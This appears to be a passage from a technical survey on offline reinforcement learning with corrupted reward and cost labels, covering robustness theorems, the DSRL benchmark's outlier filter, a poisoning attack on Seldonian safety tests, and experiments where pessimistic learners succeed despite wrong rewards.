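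The resulting guarantee allows comparison with any policy that the data cover, and it depends on a coverage ratio χ. In the tabular setting, χ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy takes an action in a state and how often the dataset does. The shortfall due to corruption is at most of order H²d√(χε). The square root increases the effect of small corruption rates on the bound, so an ε of 0.01% enters as 1%.

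The penalty contains ε, so somebody has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this by working out the corruption level from incomplete data. In their example a learner chooses between two actions. Suppose that 1% of the records are of the first action and all show a reward of 1, while the second action's rewards average one half. There are two possible explanations:

- The data are clean and the first action always pays.
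- The first action never pays, and an adversary with ε = 1% has rewritten every record of it.

A method that learns the best action from clean data must choose the first action, so it loses one half per step if the second explanation is true. This is consistent with the guarantee for full coverage, because that guarantee is vacuous once ε reaches the rarest action's share of the data. An online learner could find out which explanation is true by trying the first action more often.

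With cost labels, the first action might be a rare manoeuvre whose records show no cost. The learner can't tell from those records alone whether the manoeuvre is safe or the sensor failed. It needs an upper limit on ε from outside the dataset, for instance from people checking a sample of the original video.

### Better rates under other assumptions

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to nonlinear predictors such as neural networks. Its measure of corruption, ζ, is the total over all n episodes, so many small errors can count as much as a few large ones. In the paper's model, the corruption also happens during recording, and whoever is collecting the data reacts to it. That would fit a driver misled by a faulty warning light. A fault that affects only the log is closer to the model of Zhang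 and colleagues.

Their method gives each record a weight of 1/σᵢ² in the regression:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i \frac{\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where yᵢ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Records from thinly covered regions get a larger σᵢ and so less weight, because a false record does most harm where there are few others to contradict it. The weights depend on one another, so the method recalculates them until they settle. It also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, as Zhang and colleagues do.

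In the linear case, with well-explored data, corruption adds dζ/n to the shortfall, and Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower limit. The added error is now proportional to the corruption rather than to its square root, but the theory still requires the learner to know ζ. Corruption does not change the order of the error if ζ grows no faster than √n. A sensor with a constant failure rate violates that condition because its ζ grows in proportion to n. For cost labels, the weighting could also reduce safety, since it would give less weight to a rare record that correctly shows danger.

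A large d is a problem for all of these guarantees. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) covers problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner does not know which. The adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of whole trajectories. The paper's bounds depend on s and only logarithmically on d, so they can be useful even with more features than trajectories. This is consistent with the lower limit of order dε, because a table in which every pair has its own entry is not sparse.

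Tran and colleagues found that the usual penalties do not work well in this setting. Value iteration needs a large enough penalty at every state and action, and because the relevant features are unknown, each penalty has to allow for the worst possible set of them. The penalties become so large that the guarantee can be useless. They instead use an actor-critic method, which only has to be pessimistic about a policy's overall value. It fixes a policy, then looks for the lowest value of that policy from the starting state that is consistent with the data.

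| Result | Coverage of the data | Shortfall due to corruption | Must know corruption level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All behaviour | H³ε/ξ | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | A good policy | H²d√(χε) | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | Well explored | dζ/n | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | A good policy | H³√(sχε) | Yes |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and sampling error. The rows are not directly comparable because Ye and colleagues scale the total return to at most 1, while the others allow a reward of up to 1 per step. Tran and colleagues also scale the features differently.

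The result in the last row requires a regression that is too slow to compute for large problems. A faster regression replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, so a corruption rate of 1% gives a factor of 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even with the faster regression, Tran and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for the critic's part of the problem. Some of this theory has led to practical methods, including one by Ye and colleagues, but the guarantees do not fully apply to those methods.

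### Corrupted costs in online learning

Theorems that do include cost constraints mostly concern online learning. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, let the distributions of rewards and costs change from episode to episode. They measure the two kinds of change separately. For a single constraint, the corruption of the costs over n episodes is

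$$C_G=\min_{g}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[g_t]-g\big\rVert_1,$$

where g_t lists the costs of all state-action pairs in episode t and g is the fixed list that fits best. The reward corruption C_r has the same form, and C is the larger of the two.

The algorithm from Stradi and colleagues keeps both the total lost return and the total constraint violation to about √n + C. The violation total counts only the amounts by which episodes exceed the threshold, so a very cautious episode cannot cancel a dangerous one, just as, in their example, avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. If C is unknown, a second procedure runs about log₂ n copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C, and learns which to follow. This procedure needs at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

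Because C is the larger of two measures, unstable rewards weaken the guarantee on cost. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Its C counts only changes in the constraints, while the losses may change arbitrarily. The violation stays around √n + C, but the bound on lost reward worsens to √n + C√n if the learner sees only the outcomes of the action it chose.

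In these two papers, "corruption" means that the true costs change. For example, when a road becomes icy, the cost of driving fast goes up, and the theorems use the new cost. A sensor that stops detecting ice changes only the recorded cost. If that were treated as a change in the true cost, the undetected danger would have a cost of zero and the violation would not be counted.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes changes in the true rewards over time from an adversary's falsification of the rewards the learner observes. Only the true rewards count towards the result. The paper explains that falsification can't be treated as a change in the environment, because it can depend on the action the learner has just taken, while the environment changes before the learner acts. The paper's setting has no cost constraint, however.

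### What is missing for offline constraints

No published theorem appears to bound the true constraint violation of a policy learned offline when a fraction ε of the cost labels is wrong. The existing guarantees assume clean data or deal with estimation error. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that when the constrained problem is solved on an estimated model, the violation shrinks as 1/√n for dataset size n. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires data that cover all policies, and suggests relaxing this requirement by deliberately overestimating costs. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) analyses how uncertainty in preferences estimated from a fixed dataset affects a constrained policy.

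The closest result concerns a different kind of safety guarantee. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies tests that approve a new policy only if, with high confidence, its return is at least as high as the old policy's. The tests use importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would be more likely to produce. An attacker adds k invented trajectories to the data to get a worse policy approved. The best attack is to add k copies of one invented trajectory with the highest possible return and the highest possible weight.

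A single copy of a fabricated trajectory can make the safety test approve a worse policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old policy earns 0.5, and 1,000 uncorrupted trajectories with a total weight of 1,000 give the new policy an estimated return of 0.3. The attacker adds a ten-step trajectory in which the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action, so its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If its return is 1, the weighted average rises to 0.65. The 95% lower bound that Ozisik and Thomas analyse is then about 0.62, which exceeds the old policy's 0.5, so the new policy passes. Their proposed remedy limits the weights, but it guarantees safety only if the user knows an upper limit on k, the number of copies the attacker adds.

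### Tightening the threshold

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much false cost labels could matter for a constraint. Suppose each step has a cost of at most 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the largest possible cost return, C_max, is 1,000. Suppose also that the estimate of a policy's expected cost is the average recorded cost return of trajectories that the policy produced. Hiding the cost of 1% of the trajectories can lower this average by up to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the threshold κ is 20, a policy that appears to be exactly at the limit could have a true average of 30.

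A lower threshold during training compensates for this. If at most a fraction ε of the trajectories has false costs, requiring the recorded average to stay below

$$\kappa' = \kappa-\varepsilon\,C_{\max}$$

keeps the true average of those trajectories below κ. Here κ′ is 10. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) tightens the threshold in a similar way to absorb estimation error in online learning.

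Sampling error requires a second margin. For a policy chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of C_max√(ln 20/(2n)) at 95% confidence. With 10,000 trajectories this is 12.2, so the two margins together exceed the threshold. With 100,000 trajectories it is 3.9, which leaves a working threshold of about 6. More data would shrink the second margin further, but the first would stay at 10.

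Tightening the threshold reduces return. In the invented dataset, the best mixture at a threshold of 20 uses the dangerous behaviour in 20% of episodes and has a return of 56, given the returns of 50 and 80 assumed earlier. At a threshold of 10, only the cautious behaviour, which has a cost of 10, is allowed, and the return falls to 50. If nothing safer than the cautious behaviour exists, any further tightening would leave no permitted policy. Even if a policy with zero cost existed, this approach would stop working at ε = κ/C_max, which is 2% here.

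The margin of 10 is also too small if the learned policy differs from the one that produced the data. A policy that repeats the mislabelled behaviour five times as often as it appears in the dataset could have up to 50 units of hidden cost. Selecting trajectories that look both safe and rewarding, as CDT does, makes this shift likely.

### Worst cases and ordinary noise

Most accidental errors would do far less damage than these margins allow for. If the 1% of trajectories with hidden costs were ordinary unsafe ones from the invented dataset, with a cost of 60 each, the average would fall by 0.6 instead of 10. If a logging fault erased the costs of a random 1% of trajectories and the true average was 20, the average would fall by about 0.2. Tightening the threshold by 10 would then reduce return for almost no benefit.

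Random errors can also cancel out. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies datasets in which each trajectory has a single noisy label that equals the true return on average. The learned policy's error shrinks as 1/√n, with no floor like the one under adversarial corruption.

Random errors may be correctable even when they do not cancel out. If 60% of trajectories are unsafe and a random fifth of the verdicts flip, as in the experiment by Gelo and colleagues, about 56% will be labelled unsafe. Someone who knows the flip rate can recover the true share as (0.56 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.6. This correction does not identify which trajectories are mislabelled, so a method that selects individual trajectories could still choose dangerous ones. An adversary who flipped a fifth of the verdicts could lower the recorded share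 to 40%, and no such formula would recover the true share.

An accidental fault can still resemble the worst case. The camera that misses motorcycles makes all its errors on steps where a motorcycle is present, much as the adversary in the proof by Zhang and colleagues concentrates all its corruption on one state-action pair. If those steps make up 1% of the data, an error rate of 1% is enough to remove that hazard from the cost labels.

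## Tests with simulated outlier trajectories

A proof about the worst possible fault gives little idea of how an ordinary fault would affect a particular method. Researchers can test this more directly with a simulator. They falsify some of the labels in a dataset, train a policy on it, and run the policy in the simulator, which still computes the true costs. Liu and colleagues built such a test into the DSRL benchmark. They posted a preprint in 2023 and published the journal version in 2024, so the seven methods they tested are all from 2023 or earlier. The benchmark is still in use, and Bai and colleagues evaluated their 2026 sequence model, RCDT, on it.

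### The tasks and the recordings

The 38 tasks run in three simulators. Of the 21 in SafetyGymnasium, 16 are navigation tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, and five require a simulated body to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The eight BulletSafetyGym tasks are similar but shorter, with episodes of 100 to 500 steps instead of 500 to 1,000. The other nine use MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur a cost.

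Liu and colleagues generated all their data by computer, without human drivers or labellers. For most tasks, they trained online safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold, and recorded the trajectories. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard model of driver behaviour. To keep the data varied, they removed some of the trajectories that had nearly the same return and cost return as many others, leaving more than 75,000. In *Offline Algorithms*, the documentation for another software library, OmniSafe, the data for one of the same speed-limit tasks come from just two agents. One uses PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and the other uses a Lagrangian version of PPO.

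Because DSRL thins out similar trajectories, results for a given share of false labels don't carry over directly to a real log with the same share. Suppose a log has 1,000 nearly identical safe trips and thinning reduces them to 50. A falsely labelled trajectory among the 50 has 20 times the relative weight it would have had in the full log.

Liu and colleagues plot each dataset with one dot per trajectory, with cost return on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. On the BulletSafetyGym and speed-limit tasks, the best available return rises with cost, as expected if taking risks increases return. Many of the navigation tasks show no clear rise because the results depend so much on the random starting position. If nothing lies between the robot and its goal, the robot can earn a high return at no cost. These trajectories appear in the top left corner of the plot, where the noise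 filter also puts its outlier trajectories.

### How the noise filter works

The filter selects a percentage, called the outlier share, of the high-cost trajectories. It sets their cost returns below the cost threshold and their returns to high values, but leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged.

The invented dataset used earlier has an outlier share of 10%, since the fault relabelled 60 of the 600 unsafe trajectories. The corruption rate ε is 6%, because the filter does not affect safe trajectories. Small datasets can have very few outliers. If half of the 651 trajectories in DSRL's smallest dataset counted as high-cost, an outlier share of 1% would mean three false trajectories.

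With so few outliers, the result could depend heavily on which trajectories the filter selects. The filter is deterministic, so the same settings always produce the same dataset. This makes comparisons between methods fair, but retraining with a new random seed does not change the outliers. The variation between seeds leaves out one of the main sources of uncertainty. Researchers could measure this uncertainty by relabelling several random selections of trajectories and training on each.

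Liu and colleagues describe the relabelling in terms of totals, but DSRL stores a separate reward and cost for every step. Changing a trajectory's cost return therefore means changing the costs of individual steps, which can be done in more than one way. For example, a trajectory might have 60 dangerous steps, each with a cost of 1, and a false total of 15. Scaling the costs would reduce each one to 0.25, while erasing costs would set 45 of them to zero and leave the other 15 at their true value of 1.

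BC-Safe would treat both versions alike, because it uses only each trajectory's total cost. A cost critic learns from single steps, so scaling would make every dangerous step look a quarter as dangerous, while erasing would make most of them look harmless and leave the rest correct. Scaling would also be easier to detect if every violation in the clean data has a cost of exactly 1, because a simple search for fractional costs would find all the scaled trajectories but none of those with erased costs.

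The description also does not define "high-cost" or specify which threshold the false cost must be below. Liu and colleagues train at several thresholds, and a false cost of 15 would count as safe at a threshold of 20 but not at 10. Anyone repeating the experiment should report these choices along with the outlier share.

### Scoring against the true costs

Each score comes from running the policy in the simulator. For a policy π with an average return of R_π and an average cost return of C_π, the normalised scores are

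$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\delta}{\kappa+\delta}.$$

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task. The constant δ is nonzero only when the threshold κ is zero, to prevent division by zero. When κ is positive, the normalised cost is therefore the true cost divided by κ, and a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

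The values of r_min and r_max are set per task, not from the filtered dataset, so the false returns on outlier trajectories cannot change the scale. Normalised returns can still fall outside 0 to 1. On the speed-limit task with a four-legged "ant" robot, CPQ and BEAR-Lag both scored −1.01.

Liu and colleagues evaluated each method at three thresholds: 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other simulators. They used three random seeds and ran 20 episodes for each combination of threshold and seed, or 180 episodes per method and task. Every method except CDT needed separate training for each threshold.

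Averaging over thresholds can hide a violation. Suppose a method produces true costs of 8, 18 and 44 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40. The ratios of cost to threshold are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, so the average is 0.93 and the method counts as safe, although it exceeded the highest limit. Conversely, a method with a cost of 20 at every threshold would count as unsafe, with an average of 1.17, although it met two of the three limits.

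The benchmark ranks four criteria in order of importance:

1. Safety compliance: the policy stays within the cost limit.
2. Reward-seeking: it earns as much as it can within that limit.
3. Generalisation: the method copes with suboptimal data and unfamiliar conditions.
4. Outlier sensitivity: the method can learn from data with outlier trajectories without compromising safety.

Liu and colleagues treat the last two criteria as more advanced, and most of their experiments concern the first two. These priorities suit a benchmark whose labels come from a simulator. They are harder to defend for real recordings, where false labels can cause a policy to fail the first criterion.

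### What happened as the outliers increased

Liu and colleagues tested outlier shares of 0, 1, 5 and 10%. They plotted average scores for SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, leaving out the driving tasks. Several methods deteriorated, but the paper names only CPQ, whose reward on SafetyGymnasium fell substantially while its cost rose. Liu and colleagues call the degradation "drastic" but do not give figures or say which methods were robust.

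The journal version is the better source for the plots. Liu and colleagues corrected the main text's noise plot in the appendix of the 2023 preprint. They describe CPQ's deterioration in almost the same way in both places, so the correction did not change that conclusion.

The scores on unmodified data put the result in context. The table gives each method's average normalised cost when every label is correct.

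| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on all data | 3.03 | 3.36 | 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 |

CPQ's average cost on SafetyGymnasium was already far above the threshold before any labels were falsified, and it stayed within the limit on only seven of the 21 tasks. The noise test therefore shows an unsafe method becoming worse. It would be more useful to know how often false labels make a safe policy unsafe, but only BC-Safe had average costs below the threshold in both simulators, and even it exceeded the threshold on four SafetyGymnasium tasks. Results for individual tasks would show which policies started out safe and which of those crossed the limit.

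A few tasks also have a large influence on the averages. On the unmodified data, CPQ's normalised costs were 9.66 and 12.51 on the two tasks in which a car has to reach buttons. These two tasks account for 38% of the sum over all 21, and without them the average would be 1.92 instead of 2.79. In the plot, a large change on one such task could look like a general deterioration. Costs on the button tasks also vary widely. The cost of 12.51 has a standard deviation of 8.54 across the evaluation episodes.

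### What the invented dataset predicts

The invented dataset gives a rough idea of how costs should change at the same outlier shares. This table uses the same simplified models of learning as before and divides each true expected cost by the dataset's threshold of 20.

| Outlier share | False trajectories | BC-Safe | Lagrangian, shared states | CDT, high return requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
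| 1% | 6 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 30 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 2.38 |

BC-Safe's cost rises steadily because the outliers are mixed with 400 safe trajectories. CDT's cost rises fastest at the start because only 20 safe trajectories match the high return requested. Six outliers are enough to push CDT's cost over the limit, while going from 30 to 60 makes much less difference. If real datasets behave this way, a test that jumps from 0 to 1% outliers will miss most of the early rise. For the larger datasets, 0.2% and 0.5% would be worth adding.

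The same calculation predicts no violation for CPQ at any of these proportions if the dangerous trajectories share states. The actual result was very different, and there are at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the trajectories share few states. SafetyGymnasium's navigation tasks have random starting conditions and describe each state with up to 88 numbers, so the critic may have few correct labels to average with the false ones. Episode length may also matter, since errors can spread over more steps in a longer episode. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in episode length and simulation steps explain why the Circle tasks are harder for many methods in SafetyGymnasium than in BulletSafetyGym, although the task definitions are almost identical.

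The third possibility is that CPQ is sensitive to almost any change in its data. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of trajectories without changing any labels, most methods had lower costs with more data. The amount of data noticeably affected the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lag, while CDT performed well even with sparse data.

Relabelling a dangerous trajectory both removes a correct example of danger and adds a false example of safety. To separate these effects, researchers could run a control in which they delete the same trajectories instead of relabelling them, then train CPQ on the smaller dataset. If its cost rose just as much, the loss of correct examples would be enough to explain the result. If deletion had little effect, the false labels would be the likely cause. To test the role of shared states, researchers could also measure how close each outlier is to correctly labelled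 dangerous trajectories and compare the damage from near and distant outliers.

The filter also changes the reward and cost labels together, so it is hard to tell which change made the results worse. False high returns could lead CPQ to copy behaviour that earns little, which might explain why its reward fell. False low costs alone could explain the higher true cost. Training on one dataset with only the costs changed and another with only the returns changed would show how much each contributes. The answer may differ between tasks, because where dangerous trajectories already have high returns, as they often do in BulletSafetyGym, a false low cost alone would make them look attractive.

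### Luck and recording errors

Liu and colleagues describe their outlier trajectories both as recording errors and as "lucky" outcomes in a random task. Either can produce the same dataset, but the true costs would differ.

In the invented dataset, a critic that averages the labels estimates the cost of the dangerous behaviour at 55.5. This estimate is correct if the low costs were lucky outcomes, but 4.5 too low if they were recording errors, because the expected cost would then be 60.

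The experiment fits the account based on recording errors, because Liu and colleagues evaluate the policies in the simulator, where dangerous behaviour has its usual cost, without the extra low-cost outcomes that the filter added to the training data. To test the other account, they would have to apply the same random relabelling during evaluation. Dangerous policies would then sometimes receive the low costs that the dataset had led the learner to expect.

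A learner should therefore average a lucky trajectory with similar ones, but a false record needs to be corrected or removed.

For safety, it is usually better to discard a lucky trajectory as an error than to keep a false record as luck. Discarding the lucky trajectories in the example would raise the estimated cost from 55.5 to 60, making the policy slightly too cautious, while keeping false records would make the estimate too low. But discarding every trajectory with a high return and low cost would also remove good examples. In SafetyGymnasium's Goal tasks, some of those trajectories come from robots that started with a clear path and followed it.

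The DSRL paper uses "lucky" for both these starts and the filter's outliers, but the two differ. When a robot starts with a clear path, the recorded states can show that nothing was in the way, so a learner can work out that driving straight ahead is safe there and dangerous elsewhere. After the filter relabels a trajectory, nothing in its states or actions explains the low cost. A method could therefore handle lucky starts perfectly and still fail on the filter's outliers.

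### Errors in only one direction

The filter's errors all make dangerous trips look safe, unlike the random flips that Gelo and colleagues tested. Many real mistakes would also make safe trips look dangerous, for instance if a logging system swapped the labels of a safe trip and a dangerous one.

A test that only mislabels unsafe behaviour as safe favours cautious methods, even if they do nothing to detect false labels. For example, a method that overestimated every cost by half would have some protection against missing costs. If the labels also marked some safe behaviour as unsafe, this overestimation would do harm, because the method would treat even more harmless behaviour as dangerous. Including both kinds of error in the test would show whether a method can cope with label errors in general or is only cautious.

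The ant task above is an extreme case. With correct labels, CPQ and BEAR-Lag had a cost of zero there but a return far below the normal range. If their costs stayed at zero as the outlier share rose, the policies would look completely robust on a plot of cost alone, even though their returns would show that they were useless from the start. Such tasks also lower the average cost across the simulator and can offset violations on other tasks.

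In the invented dataset, mistakenly giving high costs to 60 of the 400 safe trajectories would remove 15% of BC-Safe's training examples but add no dangerous ones. Its expected cost would stay at 10 if the remaining trajectories were typical, whereas 60 outliers would raise it to 16.5. Its return could fall sharply, however, if the removed trajectories included the 20 that were both safe and high-return.

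### Tuning with the true costs

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network or the strength of the safety penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them by running policies in the simulator. They began with no cost limit and adjusted the general settings until most of the basic algorithms could complete the task. They then set the limit to 40 and searched for the best safety settings. Finally, they tuned settings specific to each method, such as the number of attention heads in CDT's transformer.

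They did this to compare the methods at their best, and they acknowledge that tuning offline methods without a simulator remains an open problem. The choice is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it removes part of the difficulty in a test of false labels, because someone with a corrupted dataset would probably have to use the same corrupted labels to choose the settings.

Suppose an engineer uses the invented dataset to choose between two policies. One is cautious, with a return of 50 and a cost of 10. The other is the CDT policy that imitates the 60 relabelled trajectories and the 20 safe ones with high returns. According to the labels, this second policy has a return of 80 and a cost of (60 × 15 + 20 × 10)/80 = 13.75, so it appears much better and still within the limit of 20. An engineer who relied on the labels would have no reason to reject it, although running it in a simulator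 would reveal a true cost of 47.5.

The deterioration in the DSRL experiment may therefore be smaller than it would be without access to true costs. A more realistic test would give researchers only the corrupted dataset for training and tuning. They would then run the chosen policy in the simulator once to measure its true cost, and could not change the settings afterward.

The test could also include a small set of trajectories with checked labels. If tuning on those trajectories prevented most of the harm, that would show that the settings matter as much as the training method. Without this comparison, a method might look robust in DSRL partly because the simulator was used to help choose its settings.

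### Changing the data without changing the labels

The "tempting" datasets described earlier, which have few low-cost trajectories with high returns, make learning harder even though every label is correct. DSRL's "low-reward" datasets instead omit high-return trajectories from the high-cost half of the range. Liu and colleagues found that tempting datasets usually led to high-cost, high-reward policies on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. The low-reward datasets tended to make policies safer.

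A policy can become more dangerous even when every label is correct, because the dataset has fewer trajectories that are both safe and successful. Outlier trajectories make such examples seem more common than they are. A method that handles one of these problems well could still do badly on the other.

Bai and colleagues conclude from their bound that conditioning a sequence model on a high return and a low cost does not reliably produce a good balance between the two if safe, high-return behaviour is scarce.

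In the invented dataset before relabelling, the term 1/α_F + 2 in the bound was 52. If a filter removed 15 of the 20 safe trajectories with high returns, the term would rise to 199, which would correctly indicate that the request had little support. The 60 false labels instead lowered the term to 14.5.

RCDT gives extra weight to trajectories that look both safe and successful. This helps it learn from the few that exist in a tempting dataset, but the same weighting would also favour outliers. Good results on tempting data are therefore no evidence that a method can handle false labels, and might even be a reason to test whether it can.

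DSRL lets researchers combine filters, so they could test the two problems together. In the invented dataset, suppose they first removed 15 of the 20 safe trajectories with high returns and then relabelled 60 unsafe ones. CDT's request would match five safe trajectories and 60 unsafe ones. The unsafe share would be 92%, compared with 75% without the removal, and the true average cost would rise from 47.5 to 56.2. Liu and colleagues report the effects of the filters separately, so their results do not show whether real methods respond this badly to the combination.

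The order of the filters would matter. If the researchers relabelled the unsafe trajectories first, the filter that removes high returns at low cost would also remove outliers. In the invented dataset, 460 trajectories appear safe after relabelling, and all 60 outliers are in the top half by return. Removing that half would leave 230 trajectories, all of them truly safe, and BC-Safe's expected cost would fall from 16.5 to 10.

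This suggests a crude defence, which is to distrust the trajectories that look best. It would remove the 20 genuinely safe trajectories with high returns, along with many ordinary safe ones, so the policy would probably earn less reward. The defence also depends on the outliers having high recorded returns, which a sensor that missed costs without changing the rewards would not guarantee. On tasks where risky behaviour raises the return, most of the mislabelled trajectories might still be near the top. On the Goal, Button and Push tasks, where return depends heavily on the starting position, many of them would probably remain in the lower half of returns.

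## Experiments with corrupted rewards and no safety constraint

Many experiments corrupt the rewards of tasks that have no cost labels. They isolate the effect of reward errors, whereas the DSRL filter mixes reward errors with cost errors, but they cannot measure constraint violations. They have also led to training methods that engineers might want to use on cost labels.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

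In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary offline algorithms on data in which every reward had been replaced in one of three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the true reward with its sign reversed. Under the reversed reward, the behaviour that does worst at the real task has the highest recorded return.

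Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark of simulated robots, and Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic about actions missing from the data. Two others, IQL (implicit Q-learning) and CQL (conservative Q-learning), are widely used. The fifth is the decision transformer, which CDT extends with a cost target.

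The table gives some of the D4RL scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a moderately skilled policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies of varying skill, and "medium-expert" data from both a moderately skilled policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
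| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | IQL | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | IQL | 26.7 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker, medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. On its medium dataset, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one, and it also stayed upright longer. Out of a maximum of 1,000 steps, episodes averaged 457 in the dataset, 808 for ATAC with the true reward, and more than 997 for ATAC with any of the wrong rewards.

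Some of the Meta-World results are just as odd. When the robot arm had to insert a peg at positions it had not seen in training, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed reward, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning.

### Why the learners stay near the recorded behaviour

An offline algorithm cannot try an unfamiliar action to see what happens, so most algorithms assume that the result would be bad. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

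$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0,$$

where r̃ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, and c_μ equals 1 for a state and action outside the data and 0 for anything inside. This is a constrained Markov decision process, although nobody supplied a cost label. Its cost depends only on which states and actions the dataset covers, so a wrong label cannot change it.

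Suppose every recorded reward is −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A policy that stays within the data forever then has a return of −100. In Li and colleagues' implementation of ATAC and PSPI, value estimates can fall as low as −200, twice the worst possible return. If the estimate for leaving the data is close to −200, staying is better even with the worst rewards. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

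Staying within the data is useful only if the data mostly show good behaviour. In the hopper task, a fall ends the episode, so the states just before a fall have no recorded continuation and a pessimistic learner avoids them. The longest recordings show a robot that keeps hopping forward, so a policy that stays within the data for as long as possible also hops forward. On the medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length.

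A small grid world shows the same mechanism. A learner has to reach a key without touching lava, and the recorded runs ended early if they touched it. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, but behaviour cloning failed because it copied actions regardless of whether they ended a run early.

The result is less surprising partly because Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which the robot fell in all the hopper and walker datasets with wrong rewards. Otherwise a learner could have stayed within the data by falling. Although the rewards contained no correct information, the deletions did, because someone had to identify the falls. But deletion alone does not explain ATAC's high scores. With the true reward and the falls deleted, ATAC scored 88.1 on the medium hopper data, below its scores with the wrong rewards.

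Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of wrong reward, by running policies in the simulator and comparing their true scores. An engineer with only wrong rewards could not do this. The tuning was sometimes unreliable. On the medium-expert hopper data with random rewards, PSPI scored 101.1 in the two runs used for tuning but only 58.8 in ten new runs.

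### When wrong rewards do harm

The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, cannot end an episode by falling, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. With recordings of equal length, pessimism does not favour good ones over bad ones. On the medium-expert data, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 to between 41.0 and 46.4 when the rewards were wrong, well below behaviour cloning's score.

Li and colleagues point out that varied data can also make a learner more sensitive to wrong reward labels, although researchers usually want offline datasets to be as varied as possible. The medium-replay hopper data, for example, contain many ways of staying upright, but only some of them move the robot forward quickly, and the learner needs correct rewards to choose among them.

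The results also depended on the algorithm. IQL and CQL often failed where ATAC and PSPI succeeded, probably because they were not pessimistic enough. The decision transformer's performance barely changed with the rewards on many datasets. On the medium-expert half-cheetah data, it scored 78.8 with the true reward and 81.1 with zero reward. If CDT were similarly insensitive to its cost target, false costs would do little harm, but setting a lower target would not make the policy safer.

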